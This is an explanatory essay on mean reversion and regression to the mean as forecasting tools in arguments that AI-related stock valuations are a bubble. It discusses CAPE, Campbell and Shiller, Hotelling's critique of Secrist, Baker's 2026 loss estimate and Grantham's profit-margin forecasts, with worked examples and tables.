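# Mean reversion as a forecasting heuristic in AI bubble arguments

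## What mean reversion is, and how it differs from regression to the mean

Mean reversion is the tendency of a quantity that is far from its long-run average to move back towards it over time. Many arguments that investment in artificial intelligence is a bubble depend on this tendency. The simplest is that valuations, profit margins and revenue growth will fall because they are all far above average. According to this argument, shares in companies tied to AI cost far more relative to earnings than shares usually have, the biggest of those companies keep an unusually large part of their sales as profit, and AI revenues are growing at rates that few businesses have ever sustained.

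Part of the appeal is that a forecaster can argue this way without understanding AI. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) doubts that he knows the technology or its markets well enough to project AI revenues, so he looks at the total value of US stocks relative to GDP. At the end of September 2026, that ratio was very far above its historical norm and well above its level at the dotcom peak. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the Nasdaq then lost 10% in one week of November, its steepest weekly fall since 2020. Even after that drop, Krugman was less sure of his verdict than he had been about the housing bubble twenty years earlier, because AI is new enough that historical patterns might not apply. He thinks they probably will, and most of the argument depends on that judgment.

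High valuations and high margins also compound each other. A valuation multiple is a share price divided by a measure of the business behind it, usually yearly earnings. In *Legendary investor says the AI boom masks a deeper crisis*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the asset manager GMO, thinks investors count the same prosperity twice by putting high multiples on margins that are already high. For example, a hypothetical company with sales of $100 a share, a profit margin of 13% and a price of 30 times earnings would trade at $390 a share. If the margin fell to 9% and the multiple to 20, with sales unchanged, the share price would fall 54% to $180, even though the margin and the multiple each fell by only about a third.

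"Bubble" has several meanings, some of which include a forecast. The St. Louis Fed's *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026) gives the ordinary meaning, that an asset's market price is far above its intrinsic value, which can be hard to establish at the time. This definition doesn't imply anything about future prices. In a Nobel lecture quoted by the Chicago Fed, the economist Eugene Fama took policymakers to mean something stronger, "an irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026) uses GMO's statistical test, under which a price is a bubble when it is two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values scatter around their average). An asset can meet GMO's test without being a bubble in the ordinary sense if its intrinsic value has risen along with its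 price.

### A model of the return

The basic model of mean reversion follows the gap between a quantity and its average:

next gap = φ × present gap + chance

φ (phi) lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the gap that remains, on average, from one year to the next. The chance term covers everything else that happens in the year and averages out to zero. A forecaster should expect the whole gap to close within a year if φ = 0. If φ = 1, the quantity wanders without any tendency to return to the mean, and the best forecast is today's value. After n years, the expected gap is φⁿ times the present one. The half-life, the time in which half of the gap should close, is ln(0.5)/ln(φ) years, which comes from setting φⁿ to one half and solving for n.

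In an invented example, a profit margin starts at 13%, its long-run average is 7%, and φ = 0.8, meaning that 80% of the gap is expected to remain after each year. The gap of 6 percentage points has a half-life of 3.1 years. After five years about a third of it should remain (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which puts the expected margin at about 9.0%. If sales stay flat, a fall to that margin reduces profits by 31%.

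Suppose the right average is 11%, perhaps because the economy has moved towards businesses that earn more on each sale. The gap is then only 2 points, and the same company with the same φ has a margin of about 11.7% after five years, with profits down 10%. A lasting change in the level a quantity returns to is called a shifted mean, and a forecaster who misses one will be wrong even if the quantity reverts exactly as the model describes.

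The record of a few years may not reveal the mistake, because a slow return to a low average can look much like a quick return to a higher one:

| Average margin | φ | Half-life | Expected after 5 years | Expected after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.8 | 3.1 years | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| 11% | 0.8 | 3.1 years | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| 7% | 0.95 | 13.5 years | 11.6% | 9.2% |

After five years the lower two rows differ by a tenth of a point, a difference that random variation would hide. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of one point and φ = 0.8, the actual margin after five years will vary around its forecast with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.

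A forecaster who can't decide between averages of 7% and 11% can weight them by probability, and at even odds the five-year forecast becomes 10.3%. GMO used similar reasoning about an earlier bubble in a letter that Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished. In its example, an investor who saw even odds that prices were fair or that valuations would eventually revert had good reason to prefer cheaper assets, even without knowing when the bubble would burst.

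So "it is above average and will come down" is not yet a forecast. Someone making one has to specify:

- the quantity, since the earnings multiple of the whole market, the margins of seven large companies and the revenue growth of one of them can all move in different directions;
- its average, with the period it covers and some reason to think that the mean has not shifted;
- the speed of return, because without one no outcome ever counts against the forecast;
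- the force that causes the return, such as competition in the case of margins.

Published forecasts rarely supply all four. Grantham gives a quantity (the inflation-adjusted price of US stocks) and a target (its long-term trend). His force is investor confidence reaching its limits, and his speed is "sooner or later". In *The AI boom*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) describe the force much more carefully. They offer two explanations. In the first, only a few firms initially depend on a new technology, so its failure would hurt only those firms, and investors can dilute the risk by holding other shares. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, holding other shares no longer protects them. They then demand a higher return for bearing the risk, which pushes share prices down unless profits grow fast enough to compensate. In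 the second, investors were overconfident all along and their confidence fades. Under either explanation, they expect a correction at a time nobody can know in advance.

They start from the fact that CAPE (the price of shares divided by their average earnings over the past ten years, both adjusted for inflation) is close to its historical peak. But they name no average to which it should return, and they allow that valuations could end up much higher than today's even after a correction. They are forecasting a fall at some point, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast of mean reversion.

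### Return to trend and return to normal growth

"Back to normal" can also describe two different futures, depending on whether the level of something returns to normal or only its growth rate does. Suppose a company's revenue normally grows 5% a year, and then a boom lifts growth to 40% for three years. Revenue goes from 100 to 274, instead of the 116 it would have reached at 5% growth.

If the level of revenue reverts to trend, revenue falls from 274 to 189 in the ten years after the boom, a decline of about 3.7% a year, and ends where it would have been with no boom. If only the growth rate reverts, revenue grows 5% a year from 274 and reaches 447 ten years later, still 2.4 times the old trend. The boom then leaves a permanent gain in revenue, but shareholders may still lose money if they paid a price that assumed 40% growth would last.

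Grantham's claim is about the level of prices. GMO studied more than 300 cases in which an asset's price rose two standard deviations above trend. In large developed stock markets, he writes, such prices had always fallen all the way back to the earlier trend, and he cites 1929, 1972 and 2000 in the United States. The exceptions were oil after 1970 and developing markets such as India as their economies became more capitalist; in both, the mean had shifted. He also admits that American stocks have not returned to trend since their peak in December 2021. They fell 25% in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT cut the decline short. The sample is large, but few of its cases closely resemble the present, and the most recent of those, from 2021, is so far an exception.

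### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the statistical fact that cases picked for an extreme measurement are, on average, less extreme on a second measurement that is imperfectly correlated with the first. People often use the term interchangeably with "mean reversion", but regression to the mean doesn't require anything to pull values back, and it doesn't identify a level they will return to.

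The Victorian scientist Francis Galton found regression to the mean in the heights of fathers and sons. The sons of tall fathers tended to be shorter than their fathers. *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (Friedman, 1992) points out in a footnote that the fathers of tall sons also tended to be shorter than their sons. A son's height cannot affect his father's, so the pattern is not evidence of a biological pull towards average height.

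Firms behave the same way. If the correlation between their margins in one year and the next is 0.5 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), and the spread is the same in both years, a firm two standard deviations above average this year should, on average, be one above next year, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. Luck alone can produce this. If half of the variation among firms comes from lasting quality and half from each year's luck, then about one of that firm's two standard deviations comes from quality and the other from luck. The quality carries over to next year but the luck, on average, does not, so the firm's margin is likely to fall even if the business hasn't changed.

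With only two measurements, a model of lasting quality plus yearly luck looks exactly like the mean-reversion model with φ = 0.5. A third measurement can distinguish them, because under mean reversion the expected gap keeps shrinking, from 2 to 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, while with lasting quality plus yearly luck it falls from 2 to 1 and stays there.

The effect also runs backwards in time. Firms that are two standard deviations above average this year were, on average, only one above last year. The spread of the whole group doesn't shrink, because as lucky firms drop out of the top, others from the middle have a good year and replace them. Each firm's position is measured against that year's average, so the arithmetic would be the same if margins across the whole group doubled or halved.

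### Secrist, Hotelling and Friedman

Horace Secrist, a professor at Northwestern University, mistook this effect for an economic law. For *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933), he and his assistants spent ten years studying figures from 49 department stores and from businesses in 73 other fields, and he asked 38 statisticians and economists to review the work. He grouped firms by their first-year results and followed each group's average. The averages of the best and worst groups both moved towards the middle. Secrist concluded that free competition drives business towards mediocrity, and he wanted the government to protect the better firms.

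Harold Hotelling, a mathematical statistician, reviewed the book that December. In the passage Friedman quotes, Hotelling observed that the lines would have spread apart if Secrist had sorted the firms by their results in the last year instead, so the convergence came from the method of grouping. A real test of convergence would have to show "a consistent diminution of variance" among individual firms, not among group averages.

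Secrist objected, and Hotelling (1934) answered with a short theorem. If the variance of a quantity (the square of its standard deviation) stays the same from year to year, the relation between years is linear with correlation r, and the groups are narrow, then the variance among the group averages drops to r² of its first-year value. With r = 0.5 it drops to a quarter. The other three quarters is now variance within the groups, because firms that started together scatter. Hotelling accepted that Secrist had not meant to prove a general drift to mediocrity, but thought what remained of the thesis was trivial. He compared demonstrating it with years of business ratios to "proving the multiplication table by arranging elephants in rows and columns".

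Friedman had studied under Hotelling and centered some of his best-known work on this error. Households having a bad year are overrepresented in the lowest income class, and they spend a large share of that year's income without being habitually spendthrift. This observation led to his theory that people spend according to their lasting income. He returned to the subject in 1992 because eminent economists were still making the error. A book by William Baumol, Sue Anne Batey Blackman and Edward Wolff argued that the productivity of rich countries had converged. Jeffrey Williamson's review supported the claim with a chart showing that countries further behind in 1950 grew faster up to 1979. The chart applied Secrist's method to countries instead of firms. Friedman redrew it using productivity in 1979 instead of 1950. Japan and the United States still showed convergence, but among the other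 fourteen countries the relation between growth and productivity was no longer statistically significant.

The conclusion happened to be right. Another chart in the same book showed that the spread among individual countries had narrowed, which satisfies Hotelling's test. But the economist Moses Abramovitz pointed out to Friedman that even this test has a weakness. If the data become more accurate over time, the measured spread shrinks whether or not the countries have become more alike.

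A list of the AI companies with the highest margins or the fastest growth in 2026 will include some that are very good and some that were lucky, so we should expect them as a group to lose ground against their peers. This forecast is sound and requires no view about bubbles. It does not imply that the whole sector will fall, because other AI companies may take the top places while the sector's average stays the same or rises.

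A bubble forecaster could reply that AI is itself an extreme pick, one sector out of many. That would be a reason to expect AI to lose ground against other sectors, which is again a relative claim. *'Blood in the streets'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Grantham's example of a relative gap closing. In early 2025, international shares were close to their cheapest ever relative to American ones. Over the twelve months to May 2026, GMO's emerging-market fund returned about 70% and the S&P 500 roughly 25%, so the gap narrowed even though American stocks rose. Grantham regards this as textbook mean reversion.

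## Valuations: Campbell and Shiller's forecast and AI-era stock prices

The best-known forecast of mean reversion in finance concerns the price of the US stock market relative to its earnings. An ordinary price-earnings ratio can mislead because a recession can sharply reduce a year's profits and make stocks look expensive just after they have fallen. The economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller found such spikes in the ratio in 1922, 1934 and 1992. *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook* (Campbell and Shiller, 2001) instead uses CAPE, which divides price by a ten-year average of earnings to smooth out bad years, an idea taken from a 1934 textbook by Benjamin Graham and David Dodd. CAPE averages 16.0 in their data, and its highest value before the 1990s was 28.0, in 1929.

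Campbell and Shiller's price-earnings ratio stood at 44.9 in January 2000. CEPR's *AI Bubble Monitor* (2026), by the economist Dean Baker, puts the peak at 43.8, and Multpl, a website that publishes Shiller's series, shows a high of 44.19 in December 1999. The figures differ partly because Campbell and Shiller adjusted for inflation with producer prices, while Shiller's current series uses consumer prices.

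### Why an extreme ratio has to predict something

If CAPE stays within its historical range, an extreme ratio must predict prices, earnings or both. A ratio of 44.9 would have to come down at some point, either because prices fall or because average earnings grow faster than prices. For CAPE to go from 44.9 to 16.0 in ten years with no change in real prices, average earnings would have to grow almost 11% a year after inflation. If they grew 2% a year, real prices would have to fall 57%.

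According to the random-walk theory, nobody can predict changes in stock prices, which leaves earnings or dividends to do the adjusting. Campbell and Shiller tested this with US data going back to 1872, starting with the dividend-price ratio (yearly dividends divided by the share price, so a low value means expensive stocks). That ratio had crossed its average of 4.65% 29 times, at intervals of one to twenty years. For each starting year, they measured how much dividends and prices changed before the next crossing. They then repeated the exercise over fixed periods, and with CAPE. The table gives their R² figures, the share of the variation in later growth that the starting ratio explains:

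| Starting ratio | Period | Growth in dividends or average earnings | Growth in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price | Until the next crossing | 0.25% | 63% |
| Dividend-price | 1 year | 13% | under 1% |
| Dividend-price | 10 years | 1% | 9% |
| CAPE | 10 years | 5% | 30% |

The first row shows that prices did nearly all of the adjusting. But it overstates how well anyone could have forecast them, because it measures the price change up to whenever the ratio returned to its mean, and an investor can't know that date in advance. Over a fixed year, the ratio explains almost nothing about prices. CAPE explains much more over ten years, but still leaves 70% of the variation in price growth unexplained.

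### The forecast of 1996 and what followed

On December 3, 1996, Campbell and Shiller told the Federal Reserve Board that the long-run outlook for stocks was poor. They published the argument in 1998. By early 2001, the S&P index was 80% higher in real terms than when they testified and 30% higher than when they published. They then restated the forecast more strongly because valuations had become even more extreme.

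However, Campbell and Shiller did not accept everything their regressions implied. The dividend-price ratio at the start of 2000 implied a drop of 0.6 in the logarithm of the real stock price over ten years, or a loss of about 45%. (The paper gives the loss as 55%, which is roughly the share that would remain.) CAPE implied a drop they called catastrophic. "We do not find this extreme forecast credible", they wrote, because a line fitted to ordinary years might not hold for a value so far outside the historical range. They instead forecast that real prices would grow little or fall, and that valuations would not return all the way to their old average.

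Shiller's monthly data, adjusted for consumer prices, show what happened over the following decades:

| Start | End | Change in real price | CAPE at start | CAPE at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | December 2006 | +50% | 28 | 27 |
| January 2000 | January 2010 | −39% | 44 | 21 |
| December 2000 | December 2010 | −26% | 37 | 22 |

The 1996 forecast was wrong at ten years. Real stock prices rose about 4% a year, excluding dividends, and average earnings grew about as fast, so CAPE ended the decade roughly where it began. Someone judging the forecast in March 2009 could have called it a success, because the real price was then about 24% lower than at the testimony.

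The forecast from 2000 was right. Prices fell 39% while average earnings rose about 30%, which together cut CAPE by more than half. The period in the last row starts close to the 2001 restatement. Fortune (2021) gives the index as 1,331 at the start of that period and 1,241 at the end, a small loss before inflation and a much larger one after it. The same reasoning had failed from a starting date three years before the 2000 forecast, when the ratio was far lower.

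### The dispute over the evidence

Campbell and Shiller built on work from the 1980s. James Poterba and Lawrence Summers, in *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices* (1988), compared the variance of returns over one year with the variance over several. If each year's return is independent of the last, the variance over eight years should be eight times the variance over one. Mean reversion makes the eight-year variance smaller than that, because gains and losses partly cancel. Their estimates pointed towards mean reversion, but they often could not rule out independence in individual data sets. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French (1988), among others, found that stocks that are cheap relative to dividends tend to earn higher returns afterwards. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, credit such papers with persuading academics to take the idea seriously.

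The main difficulty in testing long-horizon forecasts is the small number of separate periods. The years from 1872 to 2000 contain only twelve full decades that don't overlap. Researchers get more data points by using overlapping decades (1900 to 1910, 1901 to 1911 and so on), but neighboring points then share most of their years. A table that Shiller presented at the Jacobs Levy Center (2018) sorts every ten-year period since 1926 by its starting CAPE. Real returns averaged 9.8% a year after the lowest starting values and 0.9% after the highest, which were between 26.4 and 44.2. Returns in the highest group ranged from −6.1% to 5.8%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because nearly all of those high starting values come from the late 1920s or from 1996 to 2007. With dividends included, the return over the decade after the 1996 testimony was close to the best in that group.

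To check whether overlapping periods could have produced their result by chance, Campbell and Shiller generated 100,000 artificial histories in which the stock price was a random walk but the dividend-price ratio still returned to its average. None of these histories showed as steep a relation between the ratio and later price changes as the real data. This is good evidence that prices adjust if the ratio returns to its average, but Campbell and Shiller built that return into the simulation. William Goetzmann and Philippe Jorion (1993) ran simulations without that assumption and found strong-looking patterns somewhat more often, although the real data still looked unusual.

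The American pattern does not hold everywhere either. Campbell and Shiller looked at data from other countries starting in about 1970, using four-year periods because the records were short. Prices did most of the adjusting in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, while dividends did most of it in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland.

Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch objected that a regression fitted to the whole record uses information no forecaster had at the time. They compared regressions fitted only to earlier data with a much simpler forecast, that stocks would earn their past average. The past average almost always won. Campbell and Thompson measure this contest with a version of R²:

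out-of-sample R² = 1 − (squared errors of the regression ÷ squared errors of the past average)

A positive figure means that the regression did better. Campbell and Thompson obtained positive figures by adding two rules. The forecaster ignores any estimated relation that runs opposite to theory, and raises any forecast that stocks will do worse than safe assets to a forecast that they will do equally well. With both rules, four valuation ratios, including the inverse of CAPE, each reached an out-of-sample R² of at least 2% for annual returns. Campbell and Thompson argue that even figures this small would have been valuable to investors.

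Their second rule matters for bubble arguments because most bubble forecasters expect expensive stocks to return less than safe assets, and the rule means the improved method can never forecast that. The method can still forecast low returns on expensive stocks. The rule took effect at times in the 1960s and 1990s, when high prices led to unusually low forecasts.

### Accounting and the shifted mean

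Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, accepts CAPE as a forecasting tool but disputes the earnings data behind it. In a letter to *The Economist*, which niepelt.ch's *Consistent CAPE Ratios* summarizes, he argues that mark-to-market accounting has made reported earnings more volatile. Companies must record some falls in the market value of their assets as losses, so earnings dropped especially far in the recession of 2008 and 2009. Those losses lowered the ten-year average and made CAPE too high. Siegel reports that CAPE predicts returns better when it uses profits from the national accounts instead of reported earnings.

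The distortion is limited. If earnings are level for nine years and zero in the tenth, their average falls by 10% and CAPE rises by 11%. The losses of 2008 and 2009 also can't explain a high CAPE in 2026, because they have dropped out of the ten-year window.

A more serious objection is that the mean has shifted, and Campbell and Shiller considered several versions of it in 2001. One was that companies were investing more in things like software and customer relationships, which accountants treated as costs. Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott estimated that properly measured earnings would be 27% higher. That correction would have lowered CAPE from 44.9 to about 35, still well above the 1929 peak. Another version was that the baby-boom generation was more willing to own stocks. Campbell and Shiller answered that greater demand raises today's price without raising future earnings, so later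 returns must be lower unless demand grows again.

This reply holds even if the ratio never comes down. At a CAPE of 20, $100 buys stock with $5 of average yearly earnings, and at a CAPE of 40 it buys stock with $2.50. Rob Arnott, the founder of the investment firm Research Affiliates, and two colleagues took a similar position in *CAPE Fear* (2018). They accepted that the normal level of CAPE may have risen over time, but argued that American stocks were expensive even allowing for this.

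CAPE has spent a long time above its old average. Multpl gives a mean of 17.38 for the whole series, while GuruFocus' *Shiller PE* (2026) puts the average of the past twenty years at 27.5. A shift in the mean would produce this difference, but so would frequent overpricing during those twenty years, and the recent average includes the prices under dispute.

Recent experience has favored the view that the mean CAPE has shifted upward. In June 2021, Fortune reported a CAPE of 37.2 and warned that such levels signal poor to mediocre performance over the next five or ten years. Five years later, the S&P 500 had risen about 80%, or roughly 45% after inflation. Growth in ten-year average earnings accounted for more of the real gain than the rise in CAPE did. The ten-year forecast runs until 2031.

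### Baker's calculation

On June 8, 2026, Baker applied the long-term average CAPE to the AI boom. He put the current CAPE at 39.6, the average at just under 20, and the value of all US corporate stock at close to $80 trillion. A return to the average would cut that value by about half, a loss of close to $40 trillion, or almost $300,000 per household. He added that nobody can know when this will happen, and that the loss would be larger if profits also fell as a share of GDP.

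The calculation leaves earnings where they are, which makes sense for a sudden crash but not for a slow return. The next table shows what the same $80 trillion of stock would be worth after ten years, in today's money, if average earnings either stayed flat or grew 3% a year (an illustrative rate):

| CAPE after ten years | Earnings flat | Earnings grow 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Baker's average) | $40 trillion | $54 trillion |
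| 27.5 (20-year average) | $56 trillion | $75 trillion |
| 39.6 (no reversion) | $80 trillion | $108 trillion |

If the mean has shifted and growth is moderate, the loss is $5 trillion spread over a decade, instead of $40 trillion. That would disappoint shareholders, but few people would call it a crash.

Earnings could also grow fast enough to justify the prices. In a later issue, CEPR estimates that this would take productivity growth of 4% to 5% a year, compared with 1.5% to 2% in recent years, unless profits took an unprecedented share from wages. Investors may expect such a boom, but their expectations are weak evidence that it will come, because Campbell and Shiller found that CAPE had virtually no ability to predict productivity growth over the following ten years.

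Forward price-earnings ratios, which divide the price by the earnings analysts expect over the next year, look much less alarming than CAPE. On November 20, 2026, the economist Menzie Chinn wrote in Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* that these ratios were "way down", particularly for the seven large technology companies known as the Magnificent 7, while CAPE was still very high. In April, GuruFocus put the ordinary ratio, which uses the past year's earnings, at 25.1, close to its twenty-year average of 25.3, although recessions inflate that average.

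Rapid growth explains how the measures can disagree so much. Suppose a company's real earnings have grown 30% a year for a decade and its shares cost 25 times next year's expected earnings. Its average earnings over the past ten years are only about 40% of its current earnings, so its CAPE is 81. For a company growing 5% a year at the same forward multiple, CAPE is about 32. CAPE makes a fast-growing company look expensive even if its new earnings are secure. The forward ratio has the opposite weakness, because it relies on analysts' forecasts and treats next year's profits as normal. If AI profits turn out to be temporary, it will have made the shares look cheap just before earnings fell.

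Shiller was cautious about timing. In early 2026, when CAPE had reached 40, Shiller and Black (2026) wrote in *Quarterly Review and Outlook Using the CAPE Ratio* that the enthusiasm for AI had some characteristics of a speculative bubble. They also wrote that high valuations could persist through the year, and pointed out that worry about a bubble had become widespread.

### The fall from October to December 2026

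*U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 on October 6. The Nasdaq closed at 27,599.79 that day. By November 20 the S&P 500 was down 11.6% and the Nasdaq 18%. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost 13.8% that day and several other chip companies lost more than 12%, while most stocks outside technology rose. Prices then recovered somewhat. *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (Xinhua, 2026) gives December 4 closes of 7,297.07 for the S&P 500 and 24,186.78 for the Nasdaq. The indexes were then 6.7% and 12.4% below their October 6 levels.

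Investors had been selling AI stocks in particular. The S&P 500 fell on December 4 even though more of its stocks rose than fell, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain for the week* (2026). One cause was doubt about whether AI will earn enough to repay the investment, and a report that OpenAI's revenue was behind target added to that doubt. But Nvidia was also under scrutiny because some of its advanced chips had ended up in China, a problem that has little to do with valuations.

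CAPE has hardly moved towards its old average. Multpl listed it at 42.84 on June 2, when the S&P 500 closed at 7,609.78 (San Mateo Daily Journal). Scaling that CAPE in proportion to the index gives about 44 at the October peak and 41 on December 4, or slightly less after allowing for growth in average earnings since June. Siblis Research (2026) lists a lower CAPE of 35.1 for October, still about twice Multpl's long-run mean. The S&P 500 was only 4% lower on December 4 than in early June, when Baker warned of a loss of about half.

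A fall of 7% in two months is too small to show whether he is right, because US stock returns have a standard deviation of roughly 17% a year, or about 7% over two months. Campbell and Shiller estimated φ = 0.81 for the dividend-price ratio, which gives a half-life of 3.3 years in the model described earlier. If CAPE closed its gap at that speed and average earnings stayed flat, prices should have fallen only about 3% between October and December. Chance could easily hide the difference between that and no reversion. By October 2036, the same model would put CAPE at about 20 and real prices about 56% lower than if CAPE had stayed at 44, a difference that chance is much less likely to hide.

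## Profit margins: Jeremy Grantham's forecasts from 2000 to 2026

A return to the average CAPE would hurt shareholders even if companies kept earning as much as they do now. Jeremy Grantham, a British investor who co-founded GMO in 1977, expects earnings to fall as well. GMO publishes seven-year forecasts of after-inflation returns for each kind of asset. Its best-known forecasts for US stocks assumed that both multiples and profit margins would return to normal.

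Competition should bring profit margins back to normal. In a May 2026 interview (Excess Returns, *Full Transcript*), Grantham explains that a company with abnormal profits attracts rivals, and one with "obscene profits" attracts ferocious ones. They add capacity and cut prices until profits are ordinary again. An industry that loses money drives investors away, so nobody adds capacity. As demand grows, a shortage develops and margins recover. Grantham used to call profit margins "the most dependably mean-reverting series in finance".

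### Reversion among firms

There is good evidence that something like this happens to individual companies. Fama and French (2000), in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings*, estimated that a firm closes about 38% of the gap between its profitability and the mean each year. At that rate, φ = 0.62 and the half-life is about a year and a half. They measured profitability as return on assets (profit divided by the value of what the firm owns). LeCompte, in *Classic Research*, reports that their sample averaged 2,304 firms a year from 1964 to 1995. Reversion was faster for firms far from the mean, and faster below it than above it. LeCompte suggests that the threat of bankruptcy or takeover may push weak firms to change.

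Part of that 38% could be luck wearing off, the effect that misled Secrist, and individual firms can revert this way without the average falling. Margins for the whole market have behaved very differently from those of single firms. GMO (2017) put the average margin of S&P 500 companies at 5.0% before 1997 and 7.0% over the following twenty years. If the market's margin reverted as fast as the profitability of the firms Fama and French studied, a two-point gap would have shrunk to 0.2 points in five years. Their result therefore supports a forecast that a particular company's unusual profitability will fade, but it provides very little evidence about whether the economy-wide margin will fall.

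### Margin times multiple

Because a fall in margins compounds a fall in multiples, Grantham's forecasts can be much gloomier than one for valuations alone:

market value = sales × profit margin × multiple

If profit margins and price-to-earnings multiples both halve, the market loses three quarters of its value even if sales stay the same. Margins are high enough to fall a long way. S&P 500 companies kept about 13% of their sales as profit in the third quarter of 2025, according to the data company FactSet. Nvidia earned $31.9 billion on sales of $57.0 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025, a margin of 56%.

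GMO's averages show how much the speed of reversion matters. Before 1997, the S&P 500 had an average multiple of about 14 and an average margin of 5.0%, which made the market worth 0.7 times its sales. The later averages, a multiple of 23.4 and a margin of 7.0%, made it worth 1.6 times sales. Returning to the earlier averages would cut prices by 57% if sales stayed the same. Spread over seven years, that would reduce returns by about 11.5% a year. If margins and multiples went only two thirds of the way back and took twenty years, the reduction would be about 2.6% a year, which growing sales and dividends could easily outweigh.

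Grantham's complaint about double counting rests on what a business costs to build. Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build and normally earns $7 million a year, but earns $14 million in a boom. At 14 times earnings, its market value in the boom is almost $200 million, but a rival can build another one for $100 million. If competition will push the factory's value back to what it costs to build, a buyer should pay only about 7 times the boom profit. High margins should then go with low multiples, but in 2026 investors are paying high multiples.

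### The forecasts and what followed

GMO's reputation owes a lot to its forecast of January 2000. Edward Chancellor, a financial historian who wrote part of Grantham's *Valuing AI*, recalls there that GMO assumed both margins and valuations would revert, and that the resulting forecast seemed outlandish at the time. The firm lost business because of its views before they proved right. Grantham told Excess Returns that it lost about half its business in little more than two years. The table compares that forecast for US stocks, and several later ones, with the results, all as yearly returns after inflation.

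| Date of forecast | Period | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | 10 years | −1.9% | −3.5% |
| July 2013 | 7 years | −2.1% | +9.9% |
| September 2015 | 7 years | −0.6% | about +8% |
| End of 2016 | 7 years | −3.1% | about +10% |
| End of 2017 | 7 years | −4.4% | about +10% |
| June 2021 | 7 years | −8.0% | due in mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | 7 years | −7.2% or −4.2% | due in mid-2033 |

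The comparison for 2013 comes from My Money Blog, a personal finance site. The forecasts for 2016 and 2017 are taken from Eckett's *'Everything looks expensive or horribly expensive'*. The results for 2015 to 2017 are the S&P 500's returns, including dividends, minus consumer-price inflation.

Grantham correctly forecast poor returns in 2000, and actual returns were even lower than he predicted, but this is weak evidence that profit margins revert to the mean. CAPE fell by more than half over the following decade, which is enough to explain the poor returns. Margins fell in the financial crisis and then recovered to new highs.

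The forecasts of the 2010s were badly wrong. The 2013 forecast implied that US stocks would lose 14% in real terms over seven years, but they gained more than 90%. The four forecast periods overlap heavily, so the misses are closer to one long miss than to four. My Money Blog also checked GMO's forecasts for other assets from the end of 2010 and found that bonds returned about what GMO had expected, while emerging-market stocks returned significantly less.

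In Inker and Grantham (2015), in *GMO Quarterly Letter*, GMO's Ben Inker tried to explain the firm's forecasting mistake. He wrote that GMO had kept assuming US profitability would fall back towards its own history and the rest of the world's, but it had risen. He also showed how much the forecast depended on the choice of average. His best estimate was that margins were 24% above normal, but he considered anything from 5% to 40% plausible, which gave forecasts for US stocks ranging from +2% to −4% a year. Stocks went on to return about 8% a year, roughly six points more than even the most generous estimate of the normal margin implied, so a better estimate would not have fixed the forecast.

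For the forecast in GMO's *7-Year Asset Class Real Return Forecasts* (2021) to come true, US stocks would have to lose about 60% of their real value between early December 2026 and mid-2028.

### Why margins stayed high

By 2017 Grantham had stopped expecting profit margins to return quickly to their old average. In his letter that year, he gave many reasons why they might have settled at a higher level. Globalization made American brands more valuable and let their owners move expensive production to China. Regulation cost large companies less, relative to their size, than it cost smaller potential competitors. The Justice Department did little about monopolies, and far fewer new firms were being founded than in the 1970s and 1980s.

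But he thought cheap debt mattered most. Since 1997, real interest rates had averaged about two percentage points lower than before, and companies had borrowed more. He estimated that with the old rates and levels of debt, margins would drop 80% of the way back to their earlier average. Rivals that all have the same cheap debt should compete the benefit away by cutting prices, but Grantham concluded that monopoly, political influence and strong brands had stopped them. He expected a "limping regression" that would take twenty years and go only two thirds of the way.

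GMO's *Career Risk and Stalin's Pension Fund* (2017) describes how Grantham and two colleagues disagreed about mean reversion. James Montier expected a full reversion to the mean within seven years. Inker also used seven years, but allowed a one-in-three chance that valuations would settle at a higher average. Grantham still expected valuations to take twenty years. All three knew the same history, but the differences in speed alone were enough to produce very different advice.

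Later increases in interest rates partly tested Grantham's 2017 explanation. He wrote that any break in the chain supporting margins would have to start with higher real rates. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to above 5% in 2022 and 2023, yet by late 2025 margins were close to double the 7.0% average he had been trying to explain. FactSet and GMO use different data, but that can't account for such a large gap. Many companies had borrowed at low fixed rates for long periods, so some of the effect may still be to come, but cheap debt now looks much less likely to be the main cause of high margins.

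### Grantham's case in 2026

Grantham's current argument rests partly on GMO's study of prices that rose two standard deviations above trend. He told Excess Returns that such a price should occur about once every 44 years in a random series, and that all of the roughly 27 cases in developed stock markets returned to trend.

Even 27 independent cases without an exception would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in ten, and these cases are not independent, since bubbles often strike several countries at once. The dotcom bubble is also a weaker example than it sounds. Grantham pointed out in 2017 that US stocks stayed below trend until 1956 after the crash of 1929, and until 1987 after the peak of 1972. After the dotcom bubble, they touched the old trend only briefly in 2002 and spent just six months below it in 2009. He wrote that this should have told him something had changed.

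Grantham blames ChatGPT for the exception since December 2021. He believes that without the AI spending that followed, the United States would have had a mild recession in 2023 and stocks would have fallen another 25%. He may be right, but nobody can check this. A forecaster who explains away a miss this way must also allow that another invention could interrupt the next decline.

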